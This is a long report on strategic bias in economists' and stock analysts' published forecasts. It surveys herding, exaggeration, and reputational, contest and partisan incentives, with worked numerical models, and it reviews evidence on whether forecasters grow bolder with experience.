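# Strategic bias in professional forecasters' published predictions, and what it implies for experts' stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

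## Who publishes forecasts and what they are paid for

Strategic bias in forecasting is a gap between what a forecaster believes and what he or she publishes, caused by some reward that the published number brings. Economists have looked for it mostly among business economists, who forecast growth, inflation and interest rates, and stock analysts, who forecast company profits and share prices. Both groups publish numbers that can later be checked against outcomes, and both have good reasons to be accurate. They also have employers, clients and rivals, who may respond best to a different number from the one the forecaster would write down in private.

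A forecaster's private number summarises the probabilities they assign to different outcomes. *Introducing* (Croushore 1993), an article about a leading American forecast survey, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts economic growth of 3.5 percent. That forecaster may see a 50 percent chance of growth between 3.0 and 3.9 percent, a 20 percent chance for each of the bands just above and below, and a 5 percent chance for each band further out. An honest forecaster with these beliefs would publish the centre of that spread. Another with the same beliefs might publish 4.5 because newspapers like a striking figure, or 2.8 because that is the firm's official view, and readers could not tell from the published figure alone whether it was honest.

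People act on these figures. Croushore reports that employers and unions have used survey forecasts of inflation to settle wage contracts lasting up to three years. Central banks need forecasts because a change in interest rates takes time to affect the economy. Users who take every published number as a sincere belief can be misled. If forecasters crowd together for safety, the future looks more settled than they think it is, and if they spread out to get noticed, they look more divided than they are. A shared bias in one direction is worse than either, because averaging the forecasts will not remove it.

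### Business economists

Business economists work for banks, securities firms, manufacturers and consultancies, and some work for themselves. Laster, Bennett and Geoum classified the 129 firms that contributed growth forecasts to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995 in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Thirty were banks, 18 were industrial corporations such as Ford and DuPont, 14 were securities firms and 12 built statistical models of the whole economy. The largest group was the 38 independent forecasters, many of them consultancies named after their owners.

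An employer may want advice, publicity or both from its economist. A manufacturer's economist tracks the economy for the company's own managers, and a bad forecast leads to idle factories or missed sales. People outside the company need never hear the forecast. Banks and securities firms want advice too, but their economists also spend a good deal of time meeting clients, appearing on camera, giving speeches, writing for magazines and supplying quotations to the press, to keep the firm's name in view. Consultants need publicity most because, as Laster and colleagues put it, they "are themselves the product that they must market".

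Forecast surveys are a cheap way to get this publicity. Firms provide their forecasts for free, and the publisher draws attention to the most accurate ones. *Business Week* ran an article, with a photograph, on the economist whose forecast for the past year had come closest. The *Wall Street Journal* gave its winner a separate article, and the publisher of *Blue Chip* held an annual dinner in the winner's honour. A win can still attract attention years later. When President Clinton nominated Lawrence Meyer to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in February 1996, reporters noted that Meyer's forecasting firm had twice produced the top *Blue Chip* forecast.

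The custom continued in 2025, when the *Journal* congratulated by name the five forecasters whose forecasts for the 2024 economy were most accurate, including Joel Naroff of Naroff Economics and Lawrence Yun of the National Association of Realtors. The association posted the notice on its website.

Journalists have much less reason to seek out the year's worst forecaster, since a firm they embarrass may stop taking part. The press therefore mostly ignores bad forecasts, while good ones bring fame. It is harder to say how much this affects an economist's income, because Laster and colleagues had no pay records. They inferred what each kind of employer rewards from the kind of business it runs.

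### Stock analysts

A stock analyst follows a set of companies, usually in one industry, and publishes earnings forecasts (predictions of a company's profit, normally per share), price targets for the stock, and recommendations to buy, hold or sell. Most research on bias concerns sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and investment banks and write for those firms' clients. Buy-side analysts advise the mutual fund or other money manager that employs them, which makes money when they are right.

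*Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how brokerages make money from sell-side research that they usually give away. An upbeat report prompts clients to trade, and the brokerage earns commissions on those trades. Investment banking can bring in more, because companies pay large fees to the bank that sells their new shares. A company is unlikely to hire a bank whose own analyst thinks poorly of its stock. An analyst is called affiliated if their employer does banking business with the company they are forecasting. Brokerages also have a reason to avoid too much optimism, since clients who lose money on their advice will not stay for long.

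Banks rarely disclose what they pay individual analysts, but *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses the records of one major bank. Pay there rose with an analyst's contribution to investment banking, the size of the portfolio of stocks the analyst covered, and public recognition, especially "All-Star" status, which money managers confer in an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. The researchers found no evidence that pay rose with the accuracy of earnings forecasts. Accuracy was related to which analysts left, so it seems to have helped analysts keep their jobs more than it raised their bonuses. Bonuses made up most of analysts' pay, with a median of about $940,000 in 2001, compared with a base salary of roughly $175,000.

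One prestigious bank may not be typical, but IESE Insight, a business school's research publication, also puts the value of a star ranking at hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra pay. The poll can discourage bias as well as encourage it, because its voters are professional investors, who presumably have little use for a cheerful forecast that turns out wrong. The link between pay and banking is more troubling, and rules the SEC approved in 2002 barred firms from tying an analyst's pay to particular banking deals.

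Analysts also depend on the companies they cover for information, and a manager who dislikes a forecast can stop talking to the analyst who made it. In *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2015) surveyed 365 analysts, conducted 18 follow-up interviews, and found that private communication with a company's managers was an especially useful input to earnings forecasts.

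### Where the forecasts come from

Three of the main surveys of economists publish the forecasters' names. *Business Week* collected forecasts for its year-end issue. The *Wall Street Journal* began its survey in 1981 and has published each economist's name and employer beside the forecasts. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, count 12 participants in that survey in January 1982 and 55 in July 2002. *Blue Chip* has been published monthly since 1976. Wolters Kluwer, in *The trusted benchmark for economic and financial decision-making*, says the *Blue Chip* panel now has 40 to 50 economists and institutions, and subscribers see the individual forecasts as well as the average.

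Two other surveys do not reveal which forecaster made which prediction. The newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston started the Livingston Survey in 1946, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it twice a year. The survey's June release, *Forecasters Predict Steady Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2026), gives the medians of 17 forecasts and lists recent participants by name. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has run every quarter since 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed has run it since 1990. Anyone can look up a single panelist's forecasts over time, but only under a confidential ID number.

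The Survey of Professional Forecasters deliberately withholds who made each forecast. Croushore and Stark, who have both managed the survey, write in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2019) that academics and other users pressed them to attach names to the numbers. They resisted because they feared that names would change the forecasts. Croushore had earlier acknowledged that some economists think people take less care over a forecast they never have to answer for.

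The standard source for stock analysts' forecasts is I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System. This commercial database records each analyst's earnings forecasts for each company, so researchers can follow one analyst for years and compare each forecast with the profit the company later reported.

### Consensus, boldness, herding and exaggeration

The consensus forecast is the average, or sometimes the median, of the forecasts that a group publishes for the same quantity. Boldness is the absolute distance of one forecast from that consensus. Anyone with the published numbers can work out both. Herding and exaggeration are different, because they also involve what the forecaster thinks. To herd is to publish a number closer to the consensus, or to other public information, than one's own belief. To exaggerate is to publish a number further from the consensus than one's own belief,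 which economists also call anti-herding. Here are five invented forecasts of next year's growth, in percent:

| Forecaster | Believes | Publishes | Boldness | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | honest |
| B | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 | herding |
| C | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | honest |
| D | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | honest |
| E | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | exaggeration |

The consensus, which is the average of the published numbers, is 2.4. A and E are equally bold, but A is sincere and E has added 0.6 points for effect. B and D are equally close to the consensus, but only B is herding. Nobody could tell the sincere forecasts from the strategic ones without the "Believes" column, and data on real forecasters almost never include it. Researchers in this field have put much of their effort into working around that gap. The two distortions do not cancel out here. The five beliefs average about 2.2,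 so the consensus overstates what the group expects.

### Why the average wins

If growth turns out to be 2.0 percent, the consensus misses by 0.4 percentage points. Forecaster B does better and C does equally well, while A and D do worse and E does much worse. The squared error of the consensus always equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the consensus. In this example, that is 0.596 − 0.436 = 0.16, which is 0.4 squared. So unless everyone publishes the same number, the consensus must have a smaller squared error than the forecasters do on average, because high and low misses partly offset each other.

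In any one year, some forecasters usually beat the consensus, but they tend to be different forecasters each time. Laster and colleagues examined 38 firms that had each given *Blue Chip* at least 12 year-ahead growth forecasts. Four firms beat the consensus over the years 1977 to 1986 and ten beat it from 1987 to 1995, but none beat it in both periods. Over the whole period, the consensus beat every firm except one, and its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 22 percent below the average forecaster's.

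Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so it doesn't help when the whole panel misses a turn in interest rates. Mitchell and Pearce found that in about half of the *Journal*'s surveys, the errors in predicting the Treasury bill rate were mostly in the same direction. This happened even more often for long-term bonds and the yen.

Even so, the record makes persistent outliers hard to understand. Subscribers to *Blue Chip* see the consensus every month, and the December forecasts look much like the November ones. A participant could simply copy last month's average and finish ahead of nearly all of his or her colleagues. Good private information is a reason to depart from the consensus now and then. It does not explain a forecaster who departs from it widely, year after year, and does worse as a result; yet such forecasters exist, and independent consultants stray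 furthest. (If everyone copied, of course, the consensus would stop taking in anything new. Outliers may be useful to the public even when they are bad for their own accuracy.)

### Three readings of a biased forecast

Economists call forecasts biased when their errors do not average out to zero over time. The bias may be strategic, meaning that the forecaster publishes a forecast that differs from their best estimate to get publicity, win banking business or please their boss.

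Bias may also come from unequal losses from error. Suppose Croushore's forecaster, whose spread of possible growth rates is centred on 3.5 percent, works for a factory that loses four times as much on each unit it runs short as on each unit left over. If sales rise and fall with growth, her best planning figure is the one that growth has an 80 percent chance of not exceeding, which is a little above 4 percent. She would choose it even if nobody else saw her forecast. For this reason, Mitchell and Pearce treat unbiasedness as a requirement of rationality only where overestimates and underestimates of the same size cause equal losses.

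An outlying forecast may also be an honest mistake. Laster and colleagues cite a suggestion by the economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann that outliers are overconfident. Such forecasters publish what they believe, but they overrate their own information and give the consensus too little weight. Making a survey anonymous might remove strategic bias, but it would not correct this overconfidence.

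The same three readings are possible when an AI researcher or company head publicly states a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The last part of this report applies them to that probability, often called p(doom).

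## Why honest forecasting may not pay

The wish to be accurate cannot by itself explain why a forecaster would stray from the consensus year after year when doing so makes the forecasts less accurate. Economists have therefore modelled forecasters who also have other motives, and worked out in which direction each motive would shift the published forecast. The reputational motive is the wish to look well informed to an audience that compares the forecast with the outcome. The contest motive is the wish to be more accurate than every other forecaster, because those who tie for first share the prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare these two motives in one model in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine them and add the partisan motive, which is the wish to move the audience's belief or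 decision in one direction.

### The honest forecast

Suppose that forecasters and their audience start with the same public information about next year's growth. Their shared belief, called the prior, is a bell curve centred on m with precision v. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a more precise belief is a narrower curve. Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals the true growth rate plus a random error of precision t. Signals can differ even if all forecasters see the same public figures, because they may use different models to interpret them.

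The forecaster's best estimate lies between the prior and the signal:

honest forecast = m + (t / (t + v)) × (s − m)

With m = 2 percent, s = 4 percent and v = t = 1, the prior and the signal deserve equal weight, so the honest forecast is 3.0 percent. The forecaster expects less growth than her signal indicates because a signal so far above the prior is probably due partly to luck.

Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do. In this example growth has a variance of 1 and honest forecasts have a variance of one half. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often takes this lower variance as a sign of herding, even though honest forecasts show it too. A better benchmark is the correlation between a forecast and its error (the forecast minus the outcome), which is zero for an honest forecaster. If her high forecasts were regularly too high, her best estimates would be lower,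 and she would have reported those instead.

### Wanting to look well informed

Clients and employers cannot see a forecaster's signal, so they judge how good it was from her forecast and the eventual outcome. The closer her signal seems to have been to the outcome, the more talented she looks. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, neither she nor the audience knows her talent beforehand, and her reward rises with the audience's estimate of it.

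Suppose the audience expects honesty. If she publishes 3.0, it will infer that her signal was 4.0. She expects growth of 3.0, so she expects that signal to look a full point too high. She would rather have the audience believe that her signal was 3.0, so she publishes 2.5, as an honest forecaster with that signal would. In general, her weight on the signal falls from t/(t + v) to the square of that fraction, here from a half to a quarter.

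This makes her forecast less accurate, raising its expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.75, but the expected squared error of the signal she appears to have had falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Her behavior is a form of herding, even though she does it without seeing other forecasters' predictions.

An audience that understands her incentive will stop taking 2.5 at face value. If it learns that a forecaster with a signal of 4.0 publishes 2.5, she must publish 2.25 to pass for someone with a signal of 3.0. Each time the audience corrects for her incentive, she halves her forecast's remaining distance from 2.0. So no rule that lets the audience infer the exact signal from the forecast can be an equilibrium (a pattern in which everybody does the best they can given what the others do, and the audience's expectations are correct).

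A much cruder message can survive. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen construct, the forecaster reveals only whether her signal was above or below the prior. The audience translates "high" and "low" into

m ± √(2t / (πv(v + t)))

which is 2.56 and 1.44 in the example. These forecasts are not shaded, because growth really does average 2.56 in the cases where the forecaster says "high". They have lost detail instead. A forecaster with a signal of 4.0 and one with a signal of 2.1 send the same message, and the expected squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts and 1.0 for the prior alone. The wish to look like a good forecaster has produced a worse one. (Ottaviani and Sørensen recall a report in *The Economist* in 1995 that a sample of London dustmen had done surprisingly well at forecasting the economy. Nobody was judging the dustmen's talent.)

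Taken literally, this equilibrium is odd, since real economists publish numbers like 2.7 or 3.1, not "high" or "low". The result depends on forecasts being cheap talk, which means that they affect the forecaster only through what the audience infers from them. Shading becomes more likely if the audience is not fully rational, or if the forecaster also cares about accuracy for its own sake.

The problem would also disappear if clients committed in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, because honest forecasting would then be best. But once the outcome is known, clients learn more about a forecaster by working out what she knew. She expects them to do this, which weakens her incentive to be honest.

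Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that full honesty fails for almost any continuous information, not only for bell curves. It can also fail for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the public thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the economy will grow, and a forecaster's signal is right 70 percent of the time. After a recession signal, she still thinks growth is 63 percent likely, so she is more likely to be right if she predicts growth. Asking her for a probability does not help. A sincere forecaster would say 63 percent after a recession signal and about 90 percent after a growth signal, but saying 63 percent would reveal that she had the signal more likely to prove wrong. She therefore says 90 percent after either signal, and the audience cannot tell which one she received.

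### Wanting to win

Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that rankings in newspapers' forecasting surveys matter because the public pays limited attention, and it is easier to remember who won than by how much. A careful reader would also look at how far off every forecast was.

Their contest has a very large number of entrants, and the forecasters who are exactly right split the prize. A forecaster's expected prize from publishing a number therefore depends on the chance that it is right, divided by how many rivals will also be right if it is. Her chance of being right is highest at her honest forecast. The number of rivals who would share the prize is highest at the prior, because everyone gives the prior some weight, and falls as the outcome moves away from the prior.

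If the forecaster in the example, who believes 3.0, competes against honest rivals, she gains by publishing a higher number. At 3.1, her chance of being right is only 1 percent lower, because the top of a bell curve is nearly flat, but about 10 percent fewer rivals would be right along with her. Her best choice in this example is 4.0, her raw signal. Her chance of being right there is 37 percent of what it was at 3.0, but the number of rivals sharing the prize is only 22 percent as large, so her expected prize is about 65 percent higher.

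Her rivals reason the same way. As they spread out, the outlying positions become less lonely and the gain from moving further shrinks. The contest settles where each forecaster puts this weight on the signal:

(√(t² + 4vt) − t) / 2v

With v = t = 1, the weight is 0.618, compared with an honest weight of 0.5, and the forecast is about 3.24. The forecaster now exaggerates in equilibrium. Unlike the reputational distortion, this exaggeration persists even when the audience knows about it, because the prize depends directly on the number she publishes and not on what anyone infers from it.

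If forecasters' private signals carry almost no information, honest forecasts cluster tightly around the prior, but forecasts made to win a contest spread about as widely as the public's uncertainty about growth. Laster and colleagues had already found the same spread in a model where forecasters share all their information. Wide disagreement among economists may therefore mean that they know different things, or that they know very little and are competing for attention.

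Exaggeration harms the public less than one might expect. A reader who knows the rule forecasters follow can undo it and recover their signals. A reader who averages the forecasts may even gain from the exaggeration, because honest forecasters all give weight to the same prior, and their average therefore gives it too much. If growth is going to be 4 percent and a great many forecasters have independent errors, their signals will average 4.0 percent. Their honest forecasts would average 3.0 percent, and their contest forecasts would average 3.24 percent, which is closer to the actual figure.

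### Both motives at once

Most forecasters presumably want to look well informed and to win. Marinovic and colleagues multiply the two rewards together, raising the reputational reward to the power δ and the contest reward to the power 1 − δ. The ratio δ/(1 − δ), which they call θ, is the strength of the reputational motive relative to the contest motive. In equilibrium the forecast is m + α(θ) × (s − m), where

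α(θ) = (√(t(4v + t) − 8θv² / (t + v)) − t) / 2v

At θ = 0 this is the contest weight. With v = t = 1 it simplifies to (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2, and the forecaster with a signal of 4.0 publishes:

| Reputational weight θ | Weight on the signal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.366 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 2.41 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 2.00 |

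Here the forecaster still shades her forecast toward the prior, even though the audience sees through it. Each step toward the prior now hurts her in the contest, so she stops at a definite point instead of shading further each time the audience corrects for it. Once θ reaches 1 in this example, the contest is too weak to stop her, and no rule of this form exists. Forecasts become coarse again, as they do when only reputation matters.

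At θ = 0.25 the two distortions cancel and she publishes what she believes, so an honest forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster's motive is honest. This balance is unlikely to last, because it depends on how much forecasters and the public know. The general condition is θ = tv / (2(t + v)). If everyone's signals were four times as precise, the motives would cancel at 0.4, and forecasters with θ = 0.25 would exaggerate. The same people could therefore herd on one question and exaggerate on another without any change in what they want. Marinovic and colleagues estimate from *Business Week* growth forecasts that θ is close to zero.

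### Wanting to push the audience one way

Reputational concerns and forecasting contests push forecasts toward the prior or away from it. Neither makes forecasters too optimistic on average, because those with low signals distort their forecasts in the opposite direction from those with high signals. But a company's managers may gain if the market expects high profits, and a government may gain if voters expect prosperity, so their forecasts may be too optimistic on average.

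Marinovic and colleagues model this by changing what the audience rewards. The forecaster now does best if her signal appears to have been a fixed amount above the outcome, rather than equal to it. She therefore adds the same constant to every forecast. If the constant is 0.3 points, the balanced forecaster above publishes 3.3 when her signal is 4.0. When her signal is 0, she believes 1.0 and publishes 1.3. A stronger reward for optimism makes the constant larger, and a reward for pessimism makes it negative.

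Readers who know a forecaster's constant bias can subtract it. In practice they would have to estimate it from the forecaster's past errors, which provide little evidence if the forecaster has a short record or has only recently acquired a stake in the answer.

### Copying those who spoke first

The forecasters described so far all publish at the same time. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) study managers who decide one after another, and show that those worried about their reputations may copy earlier managers and ignore their own information.

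In their model, one manager decides whether to invest, and a second manager sees that decision before making their own. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and none of them knows which. Smart managers receive informative signals, while dumb managers receive noise. The result arises because smart managers tend to receive the same signal, and so tend to be wrong together. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) works through the case where two smart managers always receive the same signal.

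Some numbers show why that matters. Let half of all managers be smart, let good and bad investments be equally common, and let a smart manager's signal be right 80 percent of the time. If the audience takes both decisions at face value, it will rate the follower's chance of being smart like this once the outcome is known:

| | Follower proves right | Follower proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the leader | 65% | 46% |
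| Contradicted the leader | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong damages the follower's reputation far less if the leader was wrong too, an effect Scharfstein and Stein call sharing the blame. Suppose the follower's signal contradicts the leader's decision. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so success and failure look equally likely. The follower would get an average rating of 56 percent by agreeing with the leader and 33 percent by disagreeing, and so agrees whatever the signal. An audience that foresees this learns nothing from the agreement and leaves its estimate at 50 percent, which is still better for the follower than 33.

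They believed that herding required smart managers to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only when the prior takes one special value. If the leader's decision has already shifted the odds far enough, a follower with a contrary signal looks smartest by predicting the more likely outcome, as the recession forecaster did above. Correlated mistakes strengthen the incentive to herd.

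Some copying is honest, because an earlier forecast is evidence about the outcome. A forecaster is not herding if she moves toward her colleagues' forecasts because they have persuaded her.

Forecasters may also choose when to speak. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who privately knows whether he is an expert, who may learn the answer over time, or a quack, who never will. Early predictions are more informative in this model, even though there is nobody to copy. Experts speak as soon as they know something only if early correct predictions earn more credit than late ones, and some quacks must predict at every date to avoid exposure. Making a prediction lowers an analyst's standing until the outcome is known, while silence slowly raises it. Quacks take that risk only when the most highly regarded analysts receive disproportionately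 large rewards, as in a market for star analysts. Without such rewards, everyone who makes a prediction does so on the same date.

### Bold youth or bold elders

Theorists disagree about whether the reputational motive produces herding early or late in a career. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, predict that managers exaggerate when they are new and become too conservative later. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, find that managers herd when they have no private knowledge of their own ability and do the opposite when they have enough of it. Since people learn how good they are by working, this model suggests that managers herd when they are new and go against the herd later.

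In Prendergast and Stole's model, a manager runs one project for years and wants to look like a fast learner. She knows how precise her information is, but her audience can't see the true state of the project and judges her only by her decisions. People with precise information react strongly to it, so a strong early reaction makes her look able. Later, a large change of course would suggest that her earlier decisions rested on poor information, so she sticks to her position even when new evidence counts against it.

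Avery and Chevalier give Scharfstein and Stein's follower a private hint of her own ability. In the example above, contradicting the leader lowered the average follower's rating from 50 percent to 33 percent. But a follower who had good reason to think herself smart could raise her rating by contradicting the leader, if doing so convinced the audience that she was smart. She breaks even when her private probability of being smart is two thirds. When promising followers are above that threshold, they trust their own signals, and some unpromising followers exaggerate by contradicting the leader just to look promising.

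The theories differ over what people know about themselves at each age and what the audience can see. Age itself has no effect in either model. Avery and Chevalier's setting looks closer to an annual growth forecast, where the quantity is new each year and the outcome is soon known. Prendergast and Stole's looks closer to a single long-running question that a forecaster has publicly answered before, with no outcome to judge the answers by.

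Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate or play down their private information, depending on what the audience expects them to report. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that these experts exaggerate if the audience expects their overall belief. If the audience expects the raw signal, they shade toward the prior, though the ablest shade least. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters benefit from exaggerating to show off their ability mainly when public knowledge makes the prior precise. When nobody knows much, a forecast far from the prior is little evidence of ability, and the incentive to stay close to the prior outweighs the incentive to exaggerate.

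*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which past success also makes experts bolder, and tests it on award-winning stock analysts. In the model, a high reputation makes people more confident in their own signals and softens the damage from a bad outcome, so they herd less. Experts herd more when their information is highly correlated.

### What each motive predicts

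The motives affect published forecasts in different ways. The table again uses m = 2 and v = t = 1. Dispersion is the standard deviation across forecasters predicting the same outcome, and the partisan row shows otherwise honest forecasts with a constant added.

| Motive | Forecast when s = 4 | Average bias | Dispersion | Correlation of forecast with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | 3.0 | none | 0.50 | zero |
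| Reputational, audience expects honesty | 2.5 | none | 0.25 | negative |
| Reputational, audience allows for the motive | 2.56 | none | at most 0.56 | zero |
| Contest | 3.24 | none | 0.62 | positive |
| Partisan | 3.0 plus the constant | the constant | 0.50 if all share the constant | zero |

Low dispersion is weak evidence of herding. Honest forecasters with poor signals also agree closely, because they all stay near the prior. Once the audience allows for the reputational motive, dispersion can even exceed the level that honest forecasts would produce. If growth comes out at exactly 2 percent, for example, half the panel will have forecast 1.44 percent and half 2.56 percent. The correlation between forecasts and their errors is better evidence, but it cannot distinguish an honest panel from one whose reputational worries have already made its forecasts less detailed.

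These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that forecasters share a prior. Forecasters who start from different beliefs will publish different numbers even when they report honestly, and Marinovic and colleagues accept that a model with a common prior may misclassify some of that spread as exaggeration. Without a public prior, both distortions disappear, because forecasters have no shared estimate to shade toward or move away from.

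The outcome must also arrive while it can still affect the forecaster's rewards. Without an outcome, a forecasting contest can't have a winner. Reputation can still affect forecasts, but the direction of its effect is hard to predict. Marinovic and colleagues reason that forecasters who cared only about reputation and never faced an outcome would repeat the prior to hide the noise in their signals. But in Prendergast and Stole's model, a young manager who knows how precise her own signals are exaggerates under the same conditions.

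Finally, reputational rewards require an audience that compares forecasts with outcomes, and contest rewards require at least a ranking of the forecasters. A partisan forecaster needs neither if she only wants to influence a decision her audience will make today.

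## Age, standing and boldness

Prendergast and Stole expect people to exaggerate when they are new to a job and grow cautious later, while Avery and Chevalier expect the reverse. Testing either prediction takes a survey that has printed the same people's names beside their forecasts for many years, and *Business Week*'s year-end survey is one. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used it to ask whether economists move away from the consensus as they gain experience. (The paper had circulated since 1995.)

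### Economists who found their own firms

The sample covered forecasts of output, unemployment and consumer prices from 1971 to 1992, by 118 economists and 15 statistical models. As Mitchell and Pearce explain, Lamont treated a forecaster's reward as depending on two distances:

reward = R(|forecast − outcome|, |forecast − average of the other forecasts|)

The reward falls as the forecaster's error grows. Lamont used the data to test whether it also rises or falls as the forecast moves away from everyone else's. If it does neither, forecasters do best by publishing what they believe, and Lamont argued that boldness should then be unrelated to age. If employers and clients do reward or penalize distance from other forecasts, and judge newcomers and veterans differently, boldness should change over a career.

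For every ten extra years of experience, economists' forecasts of output growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, which is a lot for a number that is often only 2 or 3 percent. Lamont also found that the bolder forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy got worse as forecasters became more established. Forecasts from the statistical models showed no significant change with age, although with only 15 models a modest change would be hard to detect.

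According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), boldness changed little over the careers of economists who stayed with one employer, but it surged among 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names during those two decades. The 0.22-point figure therefore averages a large group whose boldness barely changed with a small group whose boldness rose a great deal. Mitchell and Pearce add that the decline in accuracy disappears after adjusting for self-employment. Boldness still rose with years in the survey after the same adjustment, so self-employment explains the loss of accuracy better than it explains the whole rise in boldness.

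Lamont thought that owners are bolder because they want publicity more. That is plausible, but owners also have no boss to please and no house view to follow, and economists who already hold unusual opinions may be more likely to leave a bank and set up alone. Eleven people are too few to separate these explanations. However, the economists who stayed put presumably became more secure in their jobs over the years and yet grew hardly any bolder, which is some evidence that publicity better explains the founders' boldness.

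Lamont attributes all this to reputation, but it doesn't look much like the reputational motive in theorists' models. An audience that carefully compared forecasts with outcomes would have lowered its opinion of the founders. Lamont told the University of Chicago Magazine that bad predictions do less harm than good ones do good, and that clients pay partly for "the story that goes with the number". That is closer to the contest motive, where forecasters gain nothing from either a near miss or a wild miss.

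### Looking for the same pattern in other surveys

Other researchers have mostly not found that economists grow bolder with age. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, Mitchell and Pearce found that veterans' forecasts were slightly closer to the average than newcomers'. They also cite Pons-Novell, who found that boldness in the Livingston Survey's unemployment forecasts varied with the forecaster's industry but not with age. Stark, in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), used an anonymous survey and got results that contradict Lamont's.

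In a master's thesis, *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel of Economists*, Houck (2002) tested whether individual economists moved further from the consensus over time. The test covered the five economists with the most forecasts in each of five series on inflation, growth and the yen. Distance from the consensus grew significantly in two of the 25 cases, compared with about one expected by chance. The two were David Resler's six-month forecasts of the yen and Mickey Levy's six-month forecasts of growth.

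The later work doesn't rule out Lamont's finding about founders. If setting up a firm is what makes economists bold, a panel in which few people do so should show little effect of age. The later work does undercut the general claim that economists get bolder as they get older, but the evidence from economists who kept the same employer never supported that claim well.

Mitchell and Pearce point out that although the *Journal* does not drop forecasters for having poor records, people who make extreme forecasts and get them wrong may leave to avoid the embarrassment. If so, the veterans on the panel are cautious because the bold ones have left. Through this survivorship effect, the average forecaster with 20 years' experience can differ from the average newcomer even if no individual forecaster becomes more or less bold.

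### Which economists drop out

How much survivorship matters depends on which forecasters leave. Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon (2020), in *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?*, matched named forecasts of US consumer price inflation from a Bloomberg survey with the forecasters' CVs, most of which they found on LinkedIn. The forecasts ran from 1997 to 2017, and the sample included 112 experts after people who had forecast only once were dropped. They estimated how a forecaster's record and background changed the chance that he or she would never submit another forecast.

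Less accurate forecasters were more likely to leave. A single bad month had no significant effect, but a bad run of five months did. The model multiplies the chance of leaving in a given month by e raised to 6.87 times the forecaster's average squared error. Someone who typically misses by 0.2 percentage points is therefore about 23 percent more likely to leave in any month than someone who typically misses by 0.1.

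Boldness, measured as the squared distance from the median forecast, did not predict leaving at a statistically significant level. This is limited evidence that boldness had no effect. The estimated coefficient on boldness over five months was 8.6, which is larger than the one on inaccuracy in the same units, but much less precise. Bold forecasts also tended to be inaccurate (the correlation between the two measures was 0.57), and the estimates for boldness did not hold accuracy constant. In addition, the forecasts were for a month that was nearly over, and forecasters could see each other's numbers and revise their own until shortly before the official figure came out, so few had much room to be bold.

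Still, the result counts against explaining Lamont's finding by survivorship. That explanation requires cautious economists to leave sooner than bold ones, and the Bloomberg survey gives no evidence that they do. If anything, its estimates suggest that bold forecasters leave sooner. Survivorship should also have made Lamont's veterans more accurate, since inaccurate forecasters tend to leave, but the veterans were less accurate.

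Forecasters over 50 left sooner in several versions of the model. Benchimol and colleagues think this suggests that older people who stray from the consensus are especially at risk, but they did not estimate whether boldness matters more after 50, and older people also retire. The study's records show only that someone's forecasts stopped, so a sacking looks the same as a promotion. Those with an academic background may have left sooner because they had better offers.

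### Young analysts have more to lose

Stock analysts offer a better test, because there are thousands of them and brokerages hire and fire them often. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate earnings forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, which strayed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy.

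Young analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early, and revised their forecasts more often. Publishing late lets an analyst see what colleagues think first, and revising often helps an analyst keep up as the consensus changes.

The same behaviour could still be honest, because a novice with poor information should rely on other people's. In the previous section's example, the honest forecast would drop from 3.0 percent to 2.5 percent if the forecaster's signal were a third as precise. The penalty for boldness matters more than the caution itself, because it gives young analysts a reason to be cautious besides their poor information.

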